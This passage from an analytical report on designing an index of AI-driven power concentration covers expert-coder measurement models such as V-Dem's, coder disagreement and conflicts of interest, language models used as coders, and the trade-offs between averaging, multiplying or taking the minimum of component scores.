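AI could also make leaders easier to control. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) argues that AI could give ordinary citizens cheap expertise for checking what politicians say and do. He describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which researching political questions with AI made people better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet search produced similar gains, so the experiment is evidence that AI can inform voters, but not that it informs them better than search does.

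Monitoring may be a stronger case. In 2016, Brazilian activists started a project whose software, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious payments and publishes what it finds. Checking every claim by hand would take a huge amount of work. An audit office or a small newspaper could use better AI to monitor a whole government in the same way.

But rulers can use the same savings. Page notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, about one for every 60 inhabitants. An AI system could watch everyone without those people, which would remove the risk of some of them changing sides. He also cites research which found that local unrest in China increased government demand for facial recognition technology. His hopeful scenario depends on AI agents serving their individual users, and on AI companies having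 little central influence over what those agents tell people.

AI companies may also need some people's cooperation for longer than they would like. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that these companies rely on information from journalists, researchers and artists. Information is so easy to copy that one journalist has almost no bargaining power, but a large group could negotiate over pay and how companies use its work. Collective bargaining would probably protect new information better than old, because a strike doesn't remove information from models already trained on it. A possible indicator is the share of a company's new training data covered by agreements that the data's producers can end collectively. Companies currently disclose too little about their data for anyone to calculate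 this share.

The index should record each of these gains under the component it strengthens. Rosie helps people learn what legislators would rather hide, so it belongs under independent information. A successful agreement between writers and an AI company belongs under human cooperation, in the company's record. Coders should give credit for results, such as an official repaying money, not just for the existence of a tool. They should also record who can switch the tool off, since a government might shut down an audit system that runs on its own servers when auditors need it most.

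If country B's legislature used AI to audit every ministry and forced two corrupt ministers to resign, its score for checks on the executive might rise from 0.9 to 0.95. Its score for human cooperation should stay at 0.1, because the audits wouldn't make B's leaders any more dependent on soldiers and officials.

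## Reconciling experts who disagree

Suppose five experts use a scale from 0 to 4 to rate how far the courts and legislature can stop country C's government, and they answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The average is 2, but whether that is a sensible score depends on why they disagree.

Experts may disagree because they have different information. One might know that ministers quietly ignored a court ruling that the others have never heard of. They may also agree on the facts but use the scale differently, so that one expert's "somewhat" is another's "mostly". Or they may define the concept differently. One might count a legislature that blocks every budget as a check on the government, while another counts only checks that protect citizens.

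Better evidence can settle disagreements about facts, and statistics can correct for experts who use the rating scale differently, but neither will help much if the experts are rating different things.

### V-Dem's measurement model

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how V-Dem turns its coders' independent ratings into a score. They start from a hidden trait, such as freedom from political killings, with a true value *z* for each country and year. Nobody can observe *z* directly, and each coder perceives it with some error:

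perceived value = *z* + error

The errors average zero, and their typical size is σ (sigma), which differs between coders. A reliable coder has a small σ. Each coder then turns the perceived value into a category using personal cut-points, written τ (tau). On a scale with four categories, numbered 0 to 3, a coder has three cut-points, τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, and chooses category *k* when the perceived value lies between τₖ and τₖ₊₁. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The probability that a coder chooses category *k* is therefore:

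P(*k*) = F((τₖ₊₁ − *z*) ÷ σ) − F((τₖ − *z*) ÷ σ)

F(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*.

Suppose the true value is 0.5 and two coders, Ana and Ben, both perceive it perfectly. Ana's cut-points are −1, 0 and 1, so she chooses category 2. Ben's are −0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, so he chooses category 1. Their ratings differ only because their cut-points differ. If Ben replaced Ana on the panel, a simple average of the ratings would fall even though nothing in the country had changed.

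Real coders also make mistakes. If Ana's σ is 0.5, her chance of choosing category 2 is F(1) − F(−1), or about 68%. The table adds a third coder, Chloe, who has the same cut-points as Ana but makes errors four times as large.

| Coder | Cut-points | σ | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Ben | −0.5, 0.6, 1.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 56% | 40% | 2% |
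| Chloe | −1, 0, 1 | 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 40% |

V-Dem's software estimates the true values, the cut-points and the reliabilities together, by searching for combinations that would make the actual ratings likely. If Ben rates most cases lower than Ana but puts them in the same order, the best explanation is that his cut-points are higher. If Chloe's ratings bear little relation to anyone else's, she probably has a large σ, and her ratings get less weight. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that a plain average can be inaccurate because it ignores differences in both cut-points and reliability.

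The final score comes with a margin of uncertainty, which is wider when there are few coders or when they disagree.

V-Dem also tried assuming that each year's value would be close to the previous year's. Every coder had put Germany in the lowest category for political killings during the Holocaust, but under this assumption the good scores after the war raised the scores for those years. V-Dem dropped the assumption, and an index meant to detect a sudden seizure of power should avoid it too.

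Repeated ratings are another problem, because a coder may give Sweden the same score for 50 years with one drag of the mouse, which is closer to one judgement than to 50. V-Dem therefore treats any period in which no coder changes a rating as a single observation. A quarterly AI index should do the same, because copying the last rating does not confirm it.

### Comparing coders who rate different places

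If Ana rated only country A and Ben rated only country B, a 2 for A and a 1 for B could mean that B is worse or that Ben is stricter. The model can separate these explanations only if some coders rate the same cases.

Anchoring vignettes provide such cases. They are short descriptions of imaginary situations that name no real country, so any coder can rate them. A vignette for an AI index might read: "A company runs the tax office's computers. The office could move to another supplier within eight months. The company asked for changes to a tax bill, and parliament rejected them." If Ana rates the company's power over the government as 1 and Ben rates it as 2, different information can't explain why they disagree.

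V-Dem also uses bridge coders, who rate a second country over many years, and lateral coders, who rate several extra countries at a single date, usually in 2012. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports about 600 bridge coders, or 12% of V-Dem's experts, who cover an average of 2.5 countries each. The roughly 350 lateral coders cover an average of 5.5. Lateral coders sometimes rated a country very differently from its own specialists, which made its score jump in the one year they rated. V-Dem now uses their ratings only to learn how coders use the scale.

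Coppedge and colleagues concede that all this still doesn't make countries fully comparable. Most experts know one country well and are reluctant to rate another. Comparing AI companies should be easier, because there are few leading ones and many specialists follow several of them. An AI index could require every coder to rate at least two companies.

Vignettes can also reveal disagreements about the concept. If Ben rates every vignette higher than Ana does but puts them in the same order, he is probably using the scale differently. If he puts them in a different order, he and Ana may mean different things by power. V-Dem replaces vignettes that experts order inconsistently because it reasonably assumes they are poor tools for comparing coders. Before replacing such vignettes, the builders of an AI index should check whether the coders who disagree about the order also define power differently.

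### How much coders disagree

V-Dem researchers measured disagreement on 23 questions about elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Coders' ratings of the same country and year typically varied by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Coders disagreed more about countries in the middle of the scale, places where people had little access to the media, and the distant past. Freedom of association was a partial exception, because coders disagreed most about the countries with the least of it.

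Coders also disagree much more about some countries than others. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* reports the standard deviation of coders' ratings for 2023, averaged over 54 questions. The average was around 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark but around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Coders tended to disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries.

Experts on AI and power will probably disagree at least as much as V-Dem's coders do about hard cases, because companies and armies keep much of the evidence secret. If the experts on an AI panel agreed about everything, it would be worth checking whether they had all relied on the same few sources.

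V-Dem's researchers also found few links between experts' backgrounds and their ratings, but experts who favoured participatory, deliberative or egalitarian ideas of democracy gave lower ratings for freedom of expression. So an expert's idea of democracy may affect their answers even to narrow questions. Nationality matters too, though the direction of the effect is unclear. In the same analysis, experts born in a country rated its elections more favourably, but Coppedge and colleagues report that domestic experts are generally harsher.

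### Errors that all coders share

The measurement model detects errors by comparing coders with one another, so it can't detect an error they all make. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in cut-points.

Recruiting more coders doesn't solve this. If *s* is the typical size of the shared error and σ is the typical size of each coder's own error, the typical error in the average of *n* coders is:

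√(*s*² + σ² ÷ *n*)

With a shared error of *s* = 0.4 and an individual error of σ = 0.5, five coders give a typical error of 0.46 and 100 coders give 0.40. Adding the 95 coders removes almost all of the individual error but none of the shared error.

Suppose a company secretly uses an AI model far better than any it has released. Five outside experts might all underestimate the company's power by the same amount. Because they agreed, the published margin of uncertainty would be narrow. The measurement model would also fail to detect the shared harshness that Little and Meng suspected.

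Weighting coders by their estimated reliability can even penalise the one who is right, because the estimate depends on how well a coder's ratings fit everyone else's. Suppose four coders believe a tax office could replace its cloud supplier in a month, while the fifth used to work there and knows it would take two years. If she keeps disagreeing with the others because she knows more, her ratings will get less weight. Coppedge and colleagues present this discounting as a safeguard against coders who consistently diverge from the rest, and in most cases it probably is. But when the important facts are secret, the coder who disagrees is more likely to be an insider.

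Coders should attach evidence to any rating of an important question, and editors should read the evidence behind outlying ratings before they publish a score. An AI index should also publish its coders' individual ratings without their names, as V-Dem does, so that outsiders can try different weights.

### When experts see one another's answers

The Delphi method takes almost the opposite approach to V-Dem's. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The rounds typically continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or domineering expert to sway the others.

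In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over three rounds. The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks over the next five years. On average, they put its chance of causing a catastrophe above 10%, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

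Feedback can resolve disagreements caused by misunderstandings or missing information. An expert who misread a definition can correct their answer, and one who knows of an important document can tell the others. Feedback helps less when the question is unclear. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their severity scale covered only other kinds of harm. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not how important they thought the risk was.

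Convergence destroys information when experts move towards the group without learning anything. Suppose five coders rate a company's power over a government as 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. They see the results, feel uncomfortable about being at the extremes, and change their ratings to 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3. The average is still 2.4, but the standard deviation has fallen from 1.4 to 0.5. Readers would think that the score had become much more certain, although nobody had found any new evidence. The measurement model would also overstate the certainty, because it treats each coder's errors as independent.

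V-Dem has its coders work separately because their disagreement is useful. Coppedge and colleagues argue that "the noise in the data is as informative as the signal", since disagreement shows which scores deserve less confidence.

The Delphi method works well for decisions the whole project has to share, such as how to word a question. For the scores, coders should work alone first. Organisers could then circulate documents, but not other people's ratings, and let coders revise their answers if they explain what changed their minds. Publishing the original and revised ratings would show how much the new evidence mattered.

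### Language models as coders

Language models are cheap enough to rate every country on every question. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 54 V-Dem questions about 171 countries in 2023. The prompts used V-Dem's own wording. The models could not have memorised V-Dem's ratings, because V-Dem published them after both models' training data ended.

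| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem's scores | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average difference from V-Dem's scores | 0.28 lower | 0.50 higher |
| Share of countries in which the model erred in its usual direction | About 80% | 97% |

GPT-4o tended to score democracy low, and Llama tended to score it high. Both models' scores were close to V-Dem's for countries on which human coders agreed, but further away for countries on which coders disagreed. The models were therefore least useful for the disputed cases, which are the ones V-Dem needs the most help with.

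Averaging the two models reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1, but only because their biases happened to be in opposite directions. If a model's bias were the same everywhere, V-Dem could measure it by having the model rate vignettes, then correct for it the same way it corrects for Ben's strictness. A bias that grows in difficult cases is harder to correct.

More recent models do better, but the test has become easier. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test on 53 of the questions with three newer systems: GPT-6 Luna, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial system that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV matched V-Dem's experts more closely than the other two did, and more closely than GPT-4o or Llama had. At the reported prices, JEV could answer all 9,063 questions for less than 20 cents.

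But V-Dem published its 2023 ratings in March 2024, so the newer systems may partly be reproducing ratings from their training data. A test on a single year also can't show whether a system can detect change, which is the most important task for an index of AI-driven power concentration. A system that repeated last year's score would look accurate when little had changed, but it would miss any new concentration of power.

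The biases can also vary with the country being rated. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models with the expert scores in the World Press Freedom Index. The models were more critical of countries with a free press and less critical of restrictive ones, and five of the six favoured their home country. A model may also favour the company that built it, so an AI index should test for this by having models from several developers rate the same companies, and should never use a developer's model to score that developer.

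*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using models when a shock has made it impossible to survey experts in the usual way. It also warns that models may misjudge organisations that rarely appear in their training data, that they lack insiders' knowledge, and that it is hard to tell how uncertain their answers are. All three drawbacks would matter for AI companies and armies. GPT-6 Luna illustrates the problem with uncertainty. When it compared political parties in another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tasks, 74% of its probabilities were below 1% or above 99%.

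*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using language models for a first pass over many countries, because disagreement between independent models can show which cases need experts. But it also warns that models tend towards the received view, so they may agree on the wrong answer where that view is mistaken. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

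Language models may be most useful as research assistants. V-Dem's coders don't record the facts behind their ratings, so Maerz and Weidmann's *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes having a model gather background facts with references, which coders would then verify and rank. If five coders read the same set of facts, they may all miss whatever the model left out. A project could measure this effect by asking coders to rate a few questions before and after reading the facts.

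### Who should sit on an AI panel

V-Dem chooses its coders for their expertise, connection to the country, willingness to take the task seriously, impartiality and diversity of professional backgrounds. It aims for at least three out of five coders for each country and topic to be nationals or permanent residents. Few coders cover more than four of its 15 topics, so it has used an average of 38 experts per country.

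An AI panel should divide the work in the same way, because someone who understands frontier models may know nothing about constitutional courts. For country B, lawyers and former judges could rate checks on the executive. Former officers and civil servants could judge whether the government could keep running if its staff refused to work. Engineers who have moved a ministry's data from one cloud supplier to another could estimate how long another move would take.

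The hardest decision is whether to include employees of the rated companies. V-Dem disqualifies people with close ties, past or present, to political parties or senior officials, and an equivalent rule would exclude anyone who has worked for a leading AI company. But these may be the only people who know how well the company's best internal model performs, or which employees can change the model's instructions. Excluding them would make the panel more impartial but less well informed.

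Saeri and colleagues kept experts with commercial interests on their panel, but made the answers anonymous, reported only combined results, and barred anyone with competing interests from designing the study or analysing the findings. These are sensible precautions for a survey about risks in general, but they don't remove bias from the answers. If 40% of a panel rated the industry's power one point too low and the rest rated it accurately, the average would still be 0.4 points too low.

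A better approach is for insiders to supply documents and answer factual questions, and for people with no stake in the result to assign scores based on that evidence.

| Person | What they should not rate | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee of an AI company | Their employer, its competitors and any government that regulates it | Supply facts and documents |
| Former employee who still owns shares | The same, until they sell | Supply facts and documents |
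| Academic who depends on a company's money or computing | That company and its main competitors | Rate other companies and governments |
| Government official | Their own government and its suppliers | Describe how easily their office could replace a supplier |

Competitors belong on the list because they might exaggerate a rival's power to encourage regulators to act against it. These rules might leave too few coders in a small country. In such cases, V-Dem recruits people with a range of political views so that their biases might offset one another. An AI index could do the same, as long as it labelled the affected scores and published them with and without the coders who have conflicts of interest.

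V-Dem keeps its coders' identities secret, partly because some live under repressive governments and partly because governments have reasons to influence the ratings. AI companies could put similar pressure on coders, some of whom may want to work for them one day. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot conflicts of interest, so an independent auditor should check the list of names, and the index should publish how many coders work in universities, companies, governments and elsewhere.

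The organisers of an AI index should be reluctant to remove experts for giving unusual answers, because if they often removed dissenters, the panel would soon agree with them. V-Dem looks for suspicious patterns, such as an expert giving the same rating on every question when others see variation, but it has discarded the ratings of fewer than a dozen of its more than 5,000 experts.

### Publishing rival scores

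Some disagreements will remain even when coders have the same evidence and the measurement model has corrected for how they use the scale. Suppose country A's government takes over its leading AI laboratory to stop the chief executive from becoming too powerful. Two coders think that public control spreads power and give the country a dispersal score of 0.8 for access to advanced AI. Three think the takeover has given one president control of the technology and score it 0.3. The average is 0.5, but none of the coders thinks that score is right. The model would count the disagreement as a mixture of differences in strictness and error, though no coder has made a mistake.

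Coppedge and colleagues face the same difficulty with democracy. People disagree about what the word means, so V-Dem publishes separate electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices. An AI index could likewise publish one score that counts an elected government's control of AI as dispersal and another that counts it as concentration. Each coder would answer factual questions about who can use the laboratory's models and who can overrule the president, and the same answers would be scored differently under each definition.

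Scoring rival definitions separately can produce too many versions of the index, since two definitions for each of five components would make 32. A separate score makes sense only if coders' stated definitions explain much of their disagreement and the choice of definition changes which countries look most worrying. The organisers should write these conditions down before they see any results. Otherwise, they could invent a definition to improve the score of a country they favour.

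A definition also has to be measurable. V-Dem identified seven principles of democracy but has full indices for only five, because it found no coherent way to measure the majoritarian and consensual ones.

The two scores for country A would move in opposite directions after the takeover, so readers could see that their view of the takeover depends on their view of state control. If the president then barred everyone outside his office from using the laboratory's models, both scores should fall, and people who had disagreed about the takeover could agree that power had become more concentrated.

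## Combining components by average, product or minimum

Country B in the three-country example scores 0.9 on four components and 0.1 on the need for human cooperation. To give B one overall score, whoever builds the index has to decide whether its good elections, courts, press and access to AI make up for leaders who could govern with hardly anyone's help. If those strengths do make up for it, B is nearly as safe as country A, but otherwise B may be worse off than country C, which is mediocre on every component.

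Every formula for combining components determines whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, even if nobody considered this when choosing the formula. An additive rule, such as an average, allows this. Under a necessary-condition rule, such as a product or a minimum, one very low score pulls down the overall score. Democracy researchers have argued for decades about which kind of rule is right.

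### Why strengths might make up for weaknesses

Bollen saw democracy as a hidden trait that produces what we observe. Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data*, quote him as expecting political rights and liberties to decline when democracy does. If so, press freedom and freedom of association are both imperfect measures of the same trait, and averaging them makes sense because an error in one partly cancels an error in the other. Michael Coppedge and Wolfgang Reinicke's 1990 measure belongs to the same tradition, which treats the components as partly interchangeable.

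This argument is only about measurement error. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, make the stronger claim that one freedom can partly make up for the lack of another. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, but they could join associations, protest and read independent media. People without a vote in Mussolini's Italy could do none of this. Switzerland was more democratic, and an index that multiplied everything by the right to vote would understate the difference. Coppedge and colleagues add that people in Liechtenstein before 2003 could feel they lived in a fairly democratic country, although they did not elect the executive.

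A product also stays at zero as long as any component is zero, even if the others change. Dictatorships that open up often relax censorship and tolerate opposition before they hold a competitive election. If an index multiplies press freedom by a score of zero for elections, it won't show this opening until the first competitive election. Likewise, a government that had abolished elections could then close every newspaper without lowering its score.

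### Why one failure might undo the rest

Gary Goertz, a specialist in concepts and measurement, rejects the comparison with symptoms. He argues that competitive elections are part of what democracy is, rather than an effect of it. On this view, a country without them isn't a democracy, however free its press.

Munck likewise treats the main components as necessary conditions, as do Przeworski and his colleagues. Universal suffrage and an honest vote count each do little for democracy without the other.

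The two views make different predictions. If the components are symptoms of one condition, they should rise and fall together, but parts of a definition need not. Teorell and colleagues report the correlations for years in which countries held elections:

| Pair of components | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Freedom of association and freedom of expression | 0.92 |
| Clean elections and freedom of expression | 0.77 |
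| Suffrage and freedom of association | 0.15 |
| Elected officials and clean elections | 0.16 |

"Elected officials" here means that a country holds elections, even sham ones, for its main offices. Bollen's view therefore fits civil liberties and the conduct of elections fairly well, but not the right to vote or the mere existence of elections.

A high correlation between two components is still a weak reason to let one substitute for the other. Courts and newspapers may usually lose their independence together, but an index is most useful in a country where only one of them has lost it.

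### Four formulas and three countries

For *n* components with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the common formulas are:

arithmetic mean = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) ÷ *n*

product = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

geometric mean = the *n*th root of the product

minimum = the lowest of the *n* scores

Applied to the three-country example, they give these dispersal scores:

| Formula | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
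| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Product | 0.328 | 0.066 | 0.031 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | A, C, B |

The product and the minimum both treat every component as necessary, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. B's product is twice C's, while its minimum is a fifth of C's. Deciding that every component is necessary therefore isn't enough to determine which country is in more danger.

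Munck and Verkuilen favour the product and Goertz favours the minimum. Teorell and colleagues accept that the minimum is the strictest reading of "necessary", but object that it lets a single component determine the whole score. For example, if B's elections, courts and press all fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its minimum would stay at 0.1, while its product would fall from 0.066 to 0.0001.

The geometric mean ranks countries in the same order as the product, because taking a root doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. The root only returns the result to the scale of the components. Without it, five scores of 0.8 give 0.328 and ten give 0.107, although the country scores 0.8 on every component in both cases. Products are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many components went into them.

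Another way to compare the formulas is to ask how low B's score for human cooperation would have to fall before B ranked below each of the others:

| Formula | B falls below A at | B falls below C at |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | Never |
| Geometric mean or product | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Under the arithmetic mean, B would outrank C even if its leaders needed no human cooperation. The product penalizes a low score more, but less than the phrase "necessary condition" suggests, because B's four high scores keep it above C until its leaders need almost no human cooperation.

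### Two technical traps

The product depends on where each component's zero is set. Many indices rescale each component so that the worst case in the data gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose that scores for human cooperation range from B's 0.1 to 1. After rescaling, B gets 0 and C's 0.5 becomes 0.44. B's product is now 0 and C's is 0.028, reversing their order although neither country has changed. The arithmetic mean still puts B well ahead, at 0.72 against 0.49. Anyone who multiplies components needs to define zero in words, such as "leaders could govern if everyone else refused to work", rather than take it from the data.

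The minimum has a different weakness, because it tends to select the component with the largest downward error. Suppose that country A's true score is 0.8 on all five components and experts measure each with an independent error of typically 0.1. A's minimum would then average about 0.68, while its arithmetic mean would average 0.80, with a typical error of only 0.04. The more components an index has, the more the minimum will understate the score of a country that does equally well on all of them.

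### V-Dem's electoral index

V-Dem's electoral index combines the additive and necessary-condition rules. Its five components are drawn from Dahl's account of "polyarchy", his name for real political systems that come reasonably close to the democratic ideal. V-Dem (2026) lists the indicators used for each component.

| Component | What goes into it | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | Facts about how the executive and legislature take office | 1/8 |
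| Suffrage | Share of adults with the right to vote | 1/8 |
| Clean elections | Eight indicators, including vote buying and intimidation | 1/4 |
| Freedom of association | Six indicators, including bans on parties | 1/4 |
| Freedom of expression | Eight indicators, including censorship and media bias | 1/4 |

Half of the index is the product of the five components, and half is their weighted average:

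electoral index = ½ × (officials × suffrage × elections × association × expression) + ½ × (officials ÷ 8 + suffrage ÷ 8 + elections ÷ 4 + association ÷ 4 + expression ÷ 4)

Elected officials and suffrage, which Teorell and colleagues call "façade-like" components, get less weight because a government can score well on them by meeting formal criteria. Communist states, for example, let every adult vote in elections that only the ruling party could win.

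The lower weight reduces the credit for a façade but doesn't remove it. A country with perfect scores on these two components and zero on the other three has a product of 0 and a weighted average of 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. Half of that is 0.125, so a dictatorship can get an eighth of the full score for its formal arrangements alone. Some other invented cases show how the two halves interact:

| Invented country | Product | Weighted average | Electoral index |
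|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on elected officials and suffrage, zero on the rest | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Perfect except that nobody has freedom of expression | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.64 on everything | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Perfect except that only half of adults can vote | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

One complaint is that suffrage deserves more weight, since the right to take part is one of the two main dimensions in Dahl's theory. Coppedge and colleagues answer that suffrage also multiplies everything else in the product. In the last row, denying half of adults the vote lowers the country's score by only 0.06 on the weighted average, but by 0.28 on the full index.

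V-Dem builds its liberal democracy index in a similar way, from the electoral index (*E*) and the liberal component (*L*):

liberal democracy index = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component would get exactly 0.5. Without the exponent, it would get 0.625. For Hungary in 2025, with an electoral score of 0.42 and a liberal score of 0.67, the formula adds terms of about 0.06, 0.17 and 0.08. Their unrounded sum is 0.32, which matches Hungary's published score. A country with no electoral democracy but a perfect liberal component would still score 0.25.

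The original method's way of estimating the uncertainty of the product is a poor model for other indices. Teorell and colleagues multiplied the standard errors (the typical sizes of the errors in the estimates) of clean elections, association and expression. If all three standard errors were 0.1, this would give 0.001. If the three components also each scored 0.8 and had independent errors, the standard formula would give about 0.11. An index of AI-driven power concentration that copied this step would make its products look far more certain than they are.

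### How much the formula changes the results

Some countries' components average as high as 0.77 in years when their product is zero. Among countries whose components average above 0.80, the product ranges from 0.18 to 0.94. The average therefore distinguishes better between autocracies, and the product between democracies, which Teorell and colleagues give as a reason to use both.

The additive half of V-Dem's index gives countries credit for elected officials and suffrage, even when some of their elections offered voters no real choice. This is the main reason V-Dem rates East Germany, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan as more democratic than Polity and Freedom House do, once all three indices are on the same scale. Across all countries, V-Dem's scores are lower on average, by 0.13 compared with Polity and 0.06 compared with Freedom House.

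V-Dem researchers also ran simulations to test how much their own decisions affected the scores. Changing the weights inside the additive half moved a country's score by an average of 0.050. Changing the balance between the additive half and the product had a larger effect, with an average standard deviation of 0.081. The researchers describe the results as substantially similar, which is fair for a scale from 0 to 1, but the United States lost only 0.10 on this index in 2025, a year that V-Dem's investigators considered dramatic. The comparison isn't exact, since a new formula would change a country's scores for every year and might leave the trend much the same. Still, a gap of 0.05 between two countries could easily result from the choice of formula.

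Coppedge and colleagues report that the official index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure product and a pure average. This is reassuring for a broad picture of the world but less so for a country like B, because the correlation is high mainly when components agree, and one of B's components differs from the others.

The choice of formula can also affect research findings. Gründler and Krieger (2022), in *Should we care (more) about data aggregation?*, built several democracy indices with different scales and formulas, then used each to estimate how democracy affects economic growth. The formula significantly changed the estimates, because different formulas give systematically different scores to the most and least democratic countries. They expect similar effects in other fields that use indices. Someone studying whether AI regulation slows the concentration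 of power could therefore get a different answer by changing the formula.

### How two other projects combine components

International IDEA publishes no overall score, but it still has to combine components within each of its four main scores. When components define a concept, Skaaning and Hudson suggest asking whether a low score on one reduces the value of another, and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

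For representation, they combine components in two stages, with a different rule at each. They start with five components: credible elections, free parties, elected government, effective parliament and local democracy. Factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what several measures have in common, turns these into a single score for political competition. This works much like a weighted average with weights taken from the data, so free parties can partly make up for a weak parliament. They then multiply the result by a score for suffrage, because they consider competition and the right to vote both necessary, and multiplying prevents a high competition score from making up for denying people the vote.

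For rights and the rule of law, they use factor analysis throughout, so honest officials can offset some loss of judicial independence in a country's score. They defend this on the grounds that the components are closely related, with correlations of at least 0.76 between the parts of the rule of law. They also concede that they sometimes treat parts of a concept's definition as symptoms of the concept, and that other rules for combining components might be justifiable.

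The Democracy Matrix, a project at the University of Würzburg, arranges its data in a grid of institutions and dimensions of democracy, then uses the geometric mean to score each institution, each dimension and the country as a whole. It does this because a comprehensive right to vote loses its democratic value without free elections, a reason close to Munck's. At lower levels, where indicators measure similar things, it often uses averages.

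The project rarely uses a plain product because the result shrinks as the number of variables grows. When it does multiply, it often compresses the scale to limit this shrinkage. For example, it adjusts its core scores for a country's circumstances by multiplying them by factors between 0.5 and 1, so bad circumstances can reduce a score by at most half.

The same method would work for the three-country example if human cooperation were rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1 and then multiplied by the average of the other components. B's 0.1 would become 0.55, and multiplying that by its average of 0.9 gives 0.50. A would score 0.72 and C would score 0.38. Because the rescaled rating cannot fall below 0.5, one doubtful rating cannot reduce a country's score to zero, but the score also cannot show that leaders who need nobody's cooperation have made the other components worthless.

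### Using ranks or a ladder

Some researchers would use ranks instead of averaging or multiplying scores. *Measuring democracy* (Yazgan 2025) tests the Economist Intelligence Unit's additive rule against two axioms, which are formal conditions that a good rule might have to meet. It proposes the Borda count, a method based on ranks. Each method meets the axiom that the other fails. On data from 2006 to 2020, their results differed most for the less democratic countries.

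In its simplest form, the Borda count gives a country one point for every other country it beats on each component. In the three-country example, B beats both of the others on four components and gets 8 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 1. B comes first despite having the most alarming weakness, because the method ignores the size of the gaps between scores. B would get the same 8 points whether its score for human cooperation were 0.49 or zero.

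Gerring, Pemstein and Skaaning (2021), in *An Ordinal, Concept-driven Approach to Measurement*, propose a ladder of conditions, which they call a lexical scale, for cases where the components don't reflect a common trait. Researchers put the conditions in order, and a country climbs until it reaches one it fails. A score's meaning is very clear, since every country on the third rung has met the first three conditions. But the order can greatly change a country's score. With a pass mark of 0.4, B would stay at the bottom if human cooperation came first but climb four of the five rungs if it came last, while A and C would reach the top in either order.

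### What a hybrid score means

An index that is half product and half average is much harder to interpret than a mean or a minimum. V-Dem's electoral index is built this way. A country that scores 0 on freedom of expression and 1 on every other component gets 0.375, while a country that scores 0.64 on every component gets 0.37. Readers can't tell from the scores alone that the first country has no freedom of expression and the second falls partly short on every component.

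The two halves also rest on conflicting claims, neither of which supports a score of 0.375. If freedom of expression is strictly necessary for democracy, a country without any should score zero. If other strengths can fully make up for its absence, there is no reason to include the product.

Coppedge and colleagues reply that both claims are partly right. A fraudulent count does make the right to vote nearly worthless, but people who can't vote are still better off if they can organise and protest. The index gives its additive and multiplicative halves equal weight because Coppedge and colleagues have no strong reason to prefer one. V-Dem also publishes each half separately, so anyone who rejects the compromise can use either one.

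This is a good reason to calculate both versions but a weaker reason to average them. Equal weights are a convention here rather than a finding about how democracy works. Any single number would also lose a lot of information. One dimension extracted from all of V-Dem's democracy indicators would retain only 57% of their variation.

With equal weights for all five components, the hybrid formula gives A 0.56, B 0.40 and C 0.27. B's score has the same problem as the average of 0.5 for country A's takeover of its AI laboratory, which none of the coders believed. Readers who think B's courts and elections will restrain its leaders would find 0.40 too low, and readers who think the leaders can ignore them would find it too high. Publishing B's average (0.74) and product (0.066) alongside it would at least show these readers what they disagree about.

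## Choosing a combination rule for AI-driven power

Democracy indices combine things people want more of, such as fair elections and a free press. An index of AI-driven power concentration measures a danger, so a formula that works for a democracy index can give absurd results when applied to it.

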